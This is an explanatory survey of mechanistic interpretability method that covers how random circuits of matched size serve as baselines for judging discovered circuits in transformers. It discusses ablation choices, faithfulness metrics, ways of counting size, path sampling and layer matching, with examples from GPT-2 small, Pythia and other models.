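# Random circuits of matched size as a baseline for judging discovered circuits

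## Circuits, ablation and the question a random baseline answers

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computation inside it. Much of the field's work is on circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim carry out one particular behaviour. To support such a claim, researchers usually switch off everything outside the discovered circuit, measure how much of the behaviour remains and report a high percentage. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what a part of the network chosen at random would have scored. Researchers therefore run the same test on random circuits, which are parts of the same size drawn by chance.

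### A transformer as a graph

Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs all read from a shared channel, the residual stream, and add their outputs back into it. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this addition lets any component's output reach any later component, even several layers on. These connections form a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed another's input. The model's final outputs are the logits, one number for each possible next token, with higher numbers for likelier tokens.

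GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers still use as their standard test case, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Its number of edges depends on how they are counted. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, counts 2,041, with a single input shared by all the heads in a layer. A 200-edge circuit is therefore about a tenth of the smaller graph and under one per cent of the larger.

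A circuit is a subset of the graph's nodes or edges that researchers propose as the mechanism for a given behaviour. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement.

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The natural score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, which they grouped by function. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others relay that information and direct attention away from "John", and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies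 the remaining name to the output.

### Switching parts off

The heads in a circuit also take input from components outside it, so a researcher who wants to run the circuit alone has to replace those components' signals. Replacing a component's signal in this way is called ablation, and most papers use one of three replacement values.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. The method is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average level of the signal that was removed. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

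Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the reference set keeps the sentence templates but fills them with three unrelated names. The average therefore keeps information the sentences share, such as that a name comes next, but loses information that varies between them, such as which name.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its actual value on one other prompt. Many papers call the same operation "activation patching" or "interchange intervention". Conmy and colleagues prefer it because, they argue, zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input would produce.

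### Keeping, removing and steering

Researchers test a circuit in three ways. A keep-only test measures sufficiency by ablating everything outside the circuit and running the circuit on the original prompt. The circuit does well if the output stays close to the full model's. A removal test measures necessity by ablating the circuit and letting the rest run, and the circuit does well if the behaviour collapses. In a steering test, researchers leave the whole network running, push the selected components in a chosen direction, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

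In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran both removal and steering tests on Pythia-410M, a small open model. Their prompts contain long strings of the symbols B and C, and the balance between the two shifts the model's preference between two answer words. For removal, they zeroed a few heads and measured how much of that shift disappeared. For steering, they replaced the same heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the opposite balance and measured how closely the preference moved to match. The two tests can rank the same sets of heads differently. For one ordering of the symbols, 12 heads chosen with both tests in mind scored 0.655 on removal and 0.759 on steering, while 12 heads chosen for sensitivity alone scored 0.704 and 0.648. Li and colleagues caution that a good steering result does not make the heads a sufficient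 subnetwork, since the rest of the model was still running.

Keep-only and removal tests can also disagree. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) includes a set of attention heads with near-zero estimated importance, which a circuit should leave out. Under zero ablation on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this set got the highest keep-only score for several languages, but removing it did far less damage than removing the discovered circuit. The paper's interpretation is that a keep-only score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy, where several subsets of the network can each produce the behaviour, or the silencing of heads that had been interfering. A claim that a circuit beats chance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test.

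### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness is the usual measure for keep-only tests: how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. One common formula, which appears in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), fixes both ends of the scale:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the task score averaged over the prompts, for example the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with its complement ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is 1 for the full model and 0 for the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56, the circuit 3.10 and the fully ablated model 0.50. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.60/3.06, or about 0.85. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting the fully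 ablated model's score from either. This gives 3.10/3.56, or 87%, the figure they reported for their circuit. The two versions agree only when the fully ablated model's average logit difference between the names is zero.

Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports negative ratios without adjusting them, since they show that an intervention drove the model below the floor. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scores 3.48. This circuit reproduces the model badly because it favours the answer far more strongly than the model does. Random circuits can also score above 1, so anyone comparing them with a discovered circuit has to decide beforehand whether "better" means higher or nearer to 1.

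Some papers define faithfulness as a distance, where lower is better, so a score of 0.1 can be very good in one paper and very poor in another. Conmy and colleagues measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's predictions and the circuit's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) also defines a lower score as more faithful. Wang and colleagues use both conventions, and their 87% corresponds to a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model.

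### Why a raw score cannot show that a circuit is special

Removing part of a network can do little harm because other parts compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly idle took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the same three heads lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing them together with eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A component can therefore matter a great deal in the intact model even if removing it causes only a small loss. Likewise, if a behaviour survives the ablation of a large region, that does not show that the remaining components produce it in the intact model.

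A large loss is no easier to interpret. Li and Subramani note that removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, whether or not those components have anything to do with the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from a Pythia model cut accuracy on a successor task by 38 percentage points. The selected heads were concentrated in the first layer, and ten random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers cut accuracy by 21 points on average, while the worst set cut it by 73. First-layer heads do basic input processing, so removing almost any five of them lowers accuracy. On a different task with the same model, the matched random sets had no effect, so a 38-point drop there would have been much stronger evidence that the selected heads matter for the task.

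A circuit can also score well just because it is large. Suppose a behaviour needs only five particular heads of the 144 in GPT-2 small. A random set of 130 heads contains all five about 60% of the time, but a random set of 26 does so roughly once in 7,300 draws. Finding 26 heads that preserve the behaviour might therefore be an achievement, but finding 130 is not. Shi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a prediction that if one circuit really is responsible for a task, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as the random circuit happens to contain it. Redundancy makes this calculation unreliable, since a random set may then contain a different subset that works just as well.

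A discovered circuit is the result of a long optimisation, and optimisation can exploit the score. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, using a pruning algorithm to find circuits that choose "he" or "she" to match a name. It then changed the targets to nonsense that the original model did not produce, with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

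### How far the score moves with the method

The ablation method strongly affects the score. The standard demonstration is *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which lists six choices involved in any ablation experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate at every token position or only at some. Of seven earlier circuit studies, no two had made the same choices.

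Miller and colleagues then re-tested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it partly in terms of edges but had tested it by ablating nodes, which is less precise because every later component receives the altered signal. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position. Averaging the percentage over prompts gave substantially higher results than calculating the percentage from the averages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

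Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so the differences it produces are not just measurement noise that a better method would remove. Zero ablation deletes even the information that the next token should be a name, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that work this out. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit can pass without them. They support the argument with tiny transformers compiled from a known program. In one of these, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that signal intact, so the circuit can omit the edge, but zeroing destroys the signal, so the circuit must include it. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to recover the "true" circuits imperfectly, but all three recovered them perfectly once the algorithms and the definition of the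 true circuit used the same kind of ablation.

Later work has mostly made the problem look more serious. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings of the discovery procedure at once and obtained many different IOI circuits from GPT-2 small. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found it much easier to score well under activation patching than under mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete. However, Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation.

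Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, which compares circuits of equal size. They made variants of known circuits by replacing between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. They scored each variant by faithfulness and separately checked how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on fresh prompts. In some pairs, the variant with the better faithfulness score reproduced the behaviour less well. On a task called Greater-Than, where the model completes a date range with a plausible later year, this happened in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. No replacement value was the most reliable in every comparison. When the published IOI circuit was compared with its variants, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

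Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, and some circuits happen to work better than others with the altered inputs. When they restored selected original signals, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed. However, their reference measure, behaviour on fresh prompts under resample ablation, is itself the product of an intervention, and resampling may look better than other replacement methods partly because the reference also uses it. This weakness does not affect the finding that the ranking of equal-sized circuits depends on the replacement value.

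### The question a random baseline answers

Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits shows whether an arbitrary subset of the same size, tested in the same way, would have scored as well, which the raw score alone does not reveal.

"Arbitrary" means drawn by chance under a stated rule, such as picking heads uniformly or walking at random through the graph, and the choice of rule affects how hard the baseline is to beat. "This size" means the same number of units, whether heads, neurons, edges or parameters. "In the same way" means with the same prompts, ablation and metric. If removing any part of a network lowers accuracy, the random circuits lose accuracy too, and if mean ablation inflates every circuit's score, it also inflates theirs. The comparison cannot cancel the effect that Geng and colleagues describe, where one ablation favours some equal-sized circuits over others,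 so the answer holds only for the ablation used.

Li and colleagues provide a clear instance. They selected eight heads on their symbolic prompts and removed them while the model answered questions about ordinary English reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. An unaided reader might call that modest. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer cost 0.8 points, about a tenth as much, and the modest figure becomes good evidence that these heads matter more than their neighbours. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) asks the same question of edges: it compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of identical size, and every circuit comes out at the top of its comparison. (Scrambling the network and repeating the search is a different control, which tests the discovery method more than the circuit.)

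Shi and colleagues test separately whether a circuit is equivalent to the full model and whether it does better than random circuits. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often on individual prompts. None of the four circuits they took from trained transformers, including the IOI circuit, passed this test, but they concluded that the circuits were far from being random subnetworks. Conversely, a circuit that includes most of the network may match the full model almost perfectly and still do no better than random circuits of its size.

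The comparison with random circuits also doesn't test whether an explanation of a circuit is true, for example that certain heads detect a repeated name and others copy the remaining one. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), removing the five selected heads did more damage on held-out prompts than removing practically any of 1,000 random sets, but the paper does not claim that the heads compute induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern. About 8% of random sets did as well when the measure was how much more the removal damaged induction than a control task. A component's role may even change during testing. In the LessWrong experiments on pruning, one node responded to male names in the original model but to female names once pruning had isolated the circuit, so a correct description of the isolated circuit would have been false of the original model.

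Checking such an explanation directly would require knowing the true circuit, which nobody knows for ordinary trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *INTERPBENCH* by training 86 small transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance, so that researchers could test whether their methods find those circuits.

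## Drawing random circuits of the same size

To draw a random circuit, a researcher chooses a unit to count, the number of units, and the pool of eligible network parts, then samples from that pool. The sample goes through the same ablation and scoring as the discovered circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a particularly simple example. Its model is a small transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from simulated collisions, by whether they came from a top quark. The discovered circuit has six attention heads, so each random circuit also has six, sampled from the pool of 16 heads in the model's four particle-attention layers. The researchers drew 200 such circuits, zeroed the other ten heads each time, and measured how well the model still distinguished top-quark jets from the rest on the same 50,000 test jets.

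There are only 8,008 ways to choose six heads from sixteen, so the researchers could have tested every set with about forty times as much computation. In larger models, researchers have to sample. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and there are more than 10^28 ways to choose 26 of them, the number in the IOI circuit.

### What to count

Two circuits can be the same size when measured in heads but very different sizes when measured in edges. In GPT-2 small, for example, one circuit could contain all 12 heads of a single layer, and another could contain one head from each of the 12 layers. Assume that both circuits leave out the MLPs, give each head separate query, key and value inputs, and keep every edge among the heads, the input and the output. The single-layer circuit then has 49 edges: 36 from the input to the heads (three per head), 12 from the heads to the output, and 1 from the input directly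 to the output. Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. The circuit with one head per layer also has 49 edges of these kinds, but each of its heads also feeds the three inputs of every later head. This adds 198 edges across 66 pairs of heads, for a total of 247, about five times as many as in the single-layer circuit.

This matters for the baseline because heads drawn at random usually spread over many layers. If a discovered circuit sits in one or two layers and the researcher matches only the number of heads, the random circuits will have many more internal connections than the discovered one. (Matching the number of heads in each layer largely fixes this.)

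Circuits with the same number of heads can also differ in their number of parameters. In many recent models, several heads share one set of key and value weights, so heads spread across many of these groups involve more weights than the same number of heads concentrated in a few. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained selected heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Its comparison sets had between 1.96 and 2.75 million trainable parameters, while the reference set with the same number of heads had 0.85 million. The paper reports this difference but does not correct for it. When an experiment trains the heads, matching by parameter count is arguably more natural than matching by head count.

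"Neuron" is also ambiguous. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers two definitions of an MLP neuron in its CircuitKIT software, either one dimension of the residual stream that the MLP reads and writes or one of the MLP's hidden units, which are typically four times as numerous. In GPT-2 small, 100 neurons are 13% of a layer's MLP by the first definition and 3% by the second.

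*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sometimes divides heads further, counting a head at each token position as a separate unit. This multiplies the number of units by the length of the prompt. The paper's best IOI circuit contains 0.4% of the model's units by this count. Its best circuit for Greater-Than, the date-range task, contains 5.5%, but that figure counts whole heads, so the two percentages are not comparable.

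Edge counts depend most heavily on convention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists 80,581 edges for Pythia-410M and 10,009 for Pythia-1B, which has more parameters but fewer layers and heads. A thousand edges are therefore about 1% of the first graph and 10% of the second. Even for a single published circuit, researchers have to decide which edges to count. The original description of the Greater-Than circuit includes all connections from earlier layers into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. When Conmy and colleagues converted this description into a list of edges, those connections would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they kept only the ones from early MLPs. This choice left the heads unchanged but greatly reduced the number of edges a random circuit would have to match.

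Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that their tests are sensitive to how circuit size is measured, and they encountered this problem in their own work. Between the workshop and final versions of their paper, the group changed how it counted edges, according to the notes to blei-lab's *Circuitry*, the software that accompanies the paper. Some results changed, partly because of a wider rewrite of the code, but the main message did not.

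### The number and the pool

Researchers also have to measure the size of the discovered and random circuits at the same stage. Many discovery methods select some units and then delete those with no connection to the input or the output. *S^3martCirc* (2026) defines the size of a circuit as what remains after this clean-up, and its random baseline picks k nodes. For a strict match, k should be the cleaned-up size, and the random set should still have k nodes after the same clean-up. *MINAR* (2026), a method for networks trained to execute algorithms, instead takes high-scoring edges one at a time and adds the longest path through each edge that the circuit does not yet contain. A circuit built from K such edges can therefore have many more than K edges, and the random circuits should match the final count.

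Geng and colleagues took circuits from four discovery methods and adjusted each one to exactly the size of the reference circuit for its task, so a difference in size could not explain a difference in score.

If a method ranks units instead of producing a fixed circuit, any single size would be arbitrary, so researchers draw random circuits at each size they test. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, draws random edge sets at every size, both for tests that keep only the chosen edges and for tests that remove them.

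The pool should normally contain everything the discovery method could have chosen. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) searched for 32 heads within layers 17 to 23 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and drew its random heads from those layers, which hold 224 of the model's 1,152 heads. Drawing from the whole model would have confused whether these layers matter with whether the search found the right heads within them.

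A smaller pool also increases the overlap between the random circuits and the discovered one. On average, a random set of 32 from the 224 heads shares 4.6 heads with the discovered set, compared with 0.9 if the pool is the whole model. Shared heads tend to make the random circuits look better, which reduces the discovered circuit's apparent advantage. Some researchers avoid overlap by leaving the discovered units out of the pool. In one of its controls, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) draws 100 heads without replacement from all the heads outside the discovered set, regardless of layer.

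### Uniform draws of heads

The simplest sampling rule gives every set of k heads the same chance of being drawn. It works well for heads because researchers who keep a head normally keep all its connections to the other kept components, and the residual stream links every head to the input and the output. Any set of heads therefore forms a working circuit, even if the heads are unrelated.

Hsu and colleagues adopted the statistical test of Shi and colleagues but drew their random circuits from all the nodes in the model. For another comparison, they added heads one at a time in random order and scored the circuit after each addition. This gives a random circuit of every size with little computation. However, the circuits from one ordering are nested, so an important head added early also raises the scores of all the larger circuits. Researchers need several orderings to see how much the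 scores vary by chance.

### Why uniform draws of edges fall apart

Uniform sampling works much worse for edges. An edge contributes to the behaviour only if it lies on an unbroken path from the input to the output, and a small random set of edges rarely contains such a path.

A short calculation shows how rare this is. Let N be the number of edges in the graph, k the number drawn, and p = k/N. In the version of GPT-2 small's graph with about 32,000 edges, a path can enter a layer's attention through 36 inputs (three for each of 12 heads) or skip it, and can then enter the layer's MLP or skip that. Each edge is in the draw with probability p, so the expected number of complete paths is at most

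p × [(1 + 36p)(1 + p)]^12

where each 1 stands for skipping and the p in front for the last edge, into the output. For 200 edges this comes to about 0.07. The share of draws with at least one complete path cannot exceed the average number of paths, so at least 92% of the draws contain none. In those draws nothing from the original prompt reaches the output. Under resample ablation the result is exactly that of an empty circuit.

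The problem is less severe for larger draws. A draw of 500 edges contains about four complete paths on average, and a draw of 1,000 contains several hundred, although many of the drawn edges are still not on any complete path. The problem also depends on the unit. In the coarser graph of the same model, which has 2,041 edges, most draws of 200 edges contain a complete path.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that even taking the highest-scoring edges often gives a circuit without a proper connection from input to output. Its algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. At the end it deletes any node that no path from the input reaches. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' pruning algorithm, recover 79–99% of the model's accuracy in Pythia models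 with more than 160 million parameters. Circuits of the same size from a method that scores edges independently recover 2–15%. The paper gives the risk of disconnected edge sets as its reason for preferring ACDC.

Circuit discovery usually includes a step that keeps the circuit connected. If the random circuits are drawn without such a step, the discovered circuit may score higher simply because a signal can get through it. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, discovered circuits with at least 85% faithfulness beat random edge sets of equal size by 86 to 94 percentage points, which puts the random sets close to zero. A margin this large shows that the circuit is not a random scatter of edges, but it is little evidence of whether another connected circuit would have done as well.

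Random circuits can score above zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports normalised faithfulness of about 0.1 to 0.2 for random circuits on MMLU and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline on each task rather than assume it is zero.

The way researchers run an edge circuit can also undo the size match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of the discovered circuits by up to 85 percentage points, and it would distort random draws even more. In Pythia-160M, the paper's circuits have roughly 12% of the graph's 11,467 edges. A uniform draw of that many edges includes at least one edge from nearly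 every component, so source-level evaluation would restore more than 99% of the graph. A baseline matched by edge count therefore makes sense only with edge-level evaluation.

### Sampling whole paths

Shi and colleagues avoid disconnected draws by sampling complete paths. By their definition, a circuit includes the input, the output and a set of edges that connect the two, so a scatter of loose edges would not count as a circuit at all. They start with an empty circuit, take a random walk through the graph from input to output, add all the edges on that path, and repeat until the circuit has at least k edges:

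```
Input:  graph G, target size k
C ← empty set of edges
while C has fewer than k edges:
    v ← input node
    while v is not the output node:
        e ← a randomly chosen edge that leaves v
        add e to C        (no change if C already contains e)
        v ← the node that e leads to
return C
```

G can be the full model or the complement of the discovered circuit. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits this way for each comparison.

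The algorithm checks the size only after it has completed a path, so the finished circuit can have more than k edges. In GPT-2 small the longest possible path has 25 edges, one into each layer's attention, one into each MLP and one into the output, so the circuit can exceed k by at most 24 edges. The excess is usually much smaller, because a walk that picks uniformly among the outgoing edges skips most layers and follows between four and five edges on average. This hardly matters for a circuit of several hundred edges, but it can add a tenth or more to a circuit of 20 or 30.

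The random circuits' extra edges generally put the discovered circuit at a slight disadvantage, because the random circuits keep slightly more edges in a keep-only test and remove slightly more in a removal test. If the discovered circuit still wins, the result is slightly more convincing than it would be with exactly matched sizes. This assumes that more edges help, which isn't always true. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit one after another, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because some heads in the circuit make the correct answer less likely.

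Path sampling also favours some edges over others. If each step again picks uniformly among the outgoing edges in the graph with about 32,000 edges, exactly half of all walks end with the edge from the last MLP to the output. Any particular edge from a first-layer head to a later head appears in only about one walk in 60,000. Path-sampled circuits therefore contain a large share of the edges that leave the input or enter the output, and relatively few of the edges between components in the middle. They are a harder baseline to beat than scattered edges, but they are typical of sets of short paths, not of connected circuits in general.

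Researchers could also adapt the greedy algorithm from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by replacing its scores with random numbers. This would build random circuits in nearly the same way as the discovered one. However, the algorithm finishes by deleting unreachable nodes, which would shrink the random circuits, so researchers would have to start with a larger target size and adjust it until the sizes matched.

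### The chance of containing the discovered circuit

A random circuit that contains the whole discovered circuit might be expected to do about as well. This rarely matters when the sizes are equal, because a random circuit can then contain the discovered one only by being identical to it. The chance of that is 1 in 8,008 in the jet example. But Shi and colleagues also vary k and compare the discovered circuit with much larger random ones, up to nearly the whole model. Interpreting those comparisons requires knowing how often the random circuit contains the discovered one.

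For uniform draws the answer follows from counting. Suppose the graph has N edges, the discovered circuit has c and each draw has k. A draw that contains the discovered circuit consists of those c edges plus k − c others, which come from the remaining N − c. There are C(N−c, k−c) ways to choose the others and C(N, k) possible draws in total, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The probability is therefore

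C(N−c, k−c) / C(N, k) = (k/N) × ((k−1)/(N−1)) × … × ((k−c+1)/(N−c+1))

The product has c factors. The first is k/N and the others are no larger, so the probability is at most (k/N)^c.

If the random circuits have 90% of the model's edges, the bound for a discovered circuit of 24 edges is 0.9^24, or about 0.08. That is about the size of the circuit that Shi and colleagues tested for completing Python documentation. For a circuit of 235 edges, about the size of their Greater-Than circuit, the bound is 0.9^235, or about 2 in 100 billion. A random circuit with 90% of the model's edges is therefore almost certain to miss at least one edge of a moderately large circuit.

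If the discovered circuit has 24 edges, up to eight of every 100 random circuits will contain it, so it would be unreasonable to require it to beat more than about 92% of them. Shi and colleagues therefore cap the share it can be required to beat at 1 − η, where η is the fraction of random circuits that contain it. If the discovered circuit has 235 edges, no realistic number of draws will produce a random circuit that contains all of it. A random circuit that matches its faithfulness must then do so without some of its edges, either because those edges were unnecessary or because of redundancy.

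The formula assumes that every edge is equally likely to be drawn and that edges are not drawn in groups. Path sampling breaks both assumptions. Random circuits will contain a discovered circuit more often than the formula predicts if random walks often use that circuit's edges, and less often if many of those edges run between middle layers. Shi and colleagues therefore plot the containment probability under their own sampling algorithm.

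### Equal-sized selections that are not random

Some toolkits also include comparison circuits of the same size chosen by a simple deterministic rule. In CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues compare a discovered circuit with random subgraphs and with an equally large set of the components with the largest weight magnitudes. A component's weight magnitude is usually the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which can be computed without prompts or a task.

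Random circuits control for size alone, while the largest-weights selection also controls for the general strength of the components. Components with large weights tend to write strong signals into the residual stream, so removing them may disrupt the model on almost any task, and keeping them may preserve much of its ordinary behaviour. If a discovered circuit beats random circuits but only ties with the largest-weights selection, the search may have found components that write strong signals in general and nothing specific to the behaviour.

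CircuitKIT's pruning tools allow a similar comparison with components selected by their effect on the model's general training loss. The selection rule uses gradients to estimate how much removing each component would change the loss, and keeps the components with the largest estimates. This comparison controls for how useful components are to the model in general, which weight size captures only roughly. If a circuit does better on its own task than this selection, there is stronger evidence that it is specific to that task.

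Another common comparison is between circuits from competing discovery methods, cut to the same size. This shows which method searches better, but not whether either circuit beats chance, since both could be poor or both good.

None of these rules replaces the random draws, because each gives only one circuit and therefore one score, rather than a distribution of scores. A researcher can report that the discovered circuit scored twice as high as the largest-weights selection, but cannot tell how often a random circuit of the same size would score as high as the discovered one.

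## Matching more than size

Random circuits of matched size can still be a poor comparison if they come from a different part of the network than the discovered circuit. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, encountered this problem with Ultravox, a language model that accepts audio. Das gave the model audio of six speakers talking in turn and asked what one of them talked about. Das found 100 attention heads that largely control which speaker the model describes. In a steering test, Das forced those heads to attend to only one speaker, then counted how often the model described that speaker.

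Das split the hundred heads into the 50 that attend most to the audio and the 50 that attend least. The low-attention half steered the model correctly on 85% of trials and the high-attention half on 65%. This gap came from a difference in the heads' depth, meaning the layers they sat in, and not from their attention to the audio. When Das divided the heads so that both halves had the same depth, they scored 69% and 68%, although one half still attended to the audio 2.5 times as much as the other.

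A random baseline matched only on size can mislead because discovered heads tend to cluster at certain depths, while heads drawn from the whole model are spread across all layers. If the random heads perform worse, the reason may be their layers rather than the particular heads. Researchers therefore often match random circuits on depth as well as size, and sometimes on how the components behave.

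### Where discovered heads sit

The location of the cluster varies with the model, the task and the search method. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for heads that retrieve information from long prompts. In Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, the highest-scoring heads are mostly in late layers, but in some other models they are more spread out. The scores may be biased towards late layers because the method is based on the assumption that heads affect the output directly. However, activation patching on two models also put the top ten heads in the upper layers.

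Heads with different roles in one task can also be at different depths. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examines questions that require an intermediate step. The median layer was 23 for the 14 heads that mattered mainly for the intermediate step and 31 for the nine that mattered mainly for the final answer. Randomly shuffling the labels among these heads produced a gap that large only about 1.6% of the time.

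When discovered heads cluster in certain layers, the overlap expected by chance rises. Ultravox is built on a text-only model, and Das ranked that model's heads on a written version of the speaker task. Of the top 100 heads for audio, 71 were also in the top 100 for text. Two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10. But the discovered heads cluster in the middle layers, and a random set with the same number of heads in each layer shares about 20, so a baseline that ignored depth would have underestimated the chance overlap by half.

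### Any layer, the same band, the same layer

The loosest rule draws the required number of heads at random from any layer. If the discovered circuit outperforms a typical circuit drawn this way, the difference may be due to which layers its heads are in.

Band matching draws heads uniformly from the range between the lowest and highest layers that contain a discovered head, inclusive. It rules out the explanation that the discovered circuit outperformed the random ones just because it lies in that range. But a single outlying head can make the rule useless. The five heads selected in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* are in layers 0, 1 and 11 of GPT-2 small, the first two and the last, so the band covers the whole model.

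Random heads drawn from the same band of layers as a circuit can also have a different average layer. Das's 100 heads in Ultravox span layers 10 to 30, with a mean of 22.8. The other heads in that band have a mean layer of about 19.5, so band-matched draws are on average about three layers too early. Das's two band-matched sets of 100 heads steered correctly on 45% and 53% of trials, while ten sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original 100 averaged 25%. The looser match happened to give a baseline that was harder to beat, although scores varied widely between draws.

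Layer matching gives the random control the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit. Sampling needs care when several selected heads share a layer, as in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, where three of the five are in layer 0. The study excludes the selected heads in each layer and draws the required number from the rest without replacement. Replacing each selected head independently with a random head from its layer would be simpler, but with 12 heads per layer, about three quarters of such draws would include a selected head, pick the same head twice, or both.

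The same experiment shows how much depth can matter. It removed heads one at a time, measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, and scored each set by the average fall. The selected heads averaged 0.412, layer-matched sets 0.051 and any-layer sets 0.029. The any-layer sets could include the five selected heads, which account for about half of the 0.029. Without them the any-layer average is roughly 0.015, so drawing from the same layers as the selected heads more than triples the baseline. The selected heads' average is still eight times the layer-matched one.

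A win over layer-matched sets supports the claim that these heads matter more than their neighbours. It rules out the explanation, which Xu (2026) describes in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, that removing any few heads in those layers would have had a similar effect. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four first-layer heads cut its accuracy from about 96% to about 20%. Removing four other first-layer heads, or ten heads from later layers, left accuracy unchanged.

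Xu also recommends removing every head in the circuit's layers, as an upper bound on the damage. If removing a few heads does nearly as much damage as removing all the heads in their layers, then most of what attention in those layers contributes to the task depends on those few heads.

Layer matching requires each layer to have enough heads outside the discovered circuit. If the circuit contains seven of a layer's 12 heads, only five remain for the random circuit. The researcher then has to let the two circuits overlap or take heads from a neighbouring layer.

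A layer-matched set is also a valid control only for the circuit whose layers it matches. Das tested another hundred heads in Ultravox, chosen by an established score that ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the speaker in question. Intervening on these heads steered the model correctly on 1.7% of trials, below the 8.0% it reached with no intervention. Ten random sets of a hundred heads had averaged 25%, so the score seemed to pick heads that were worse than random.

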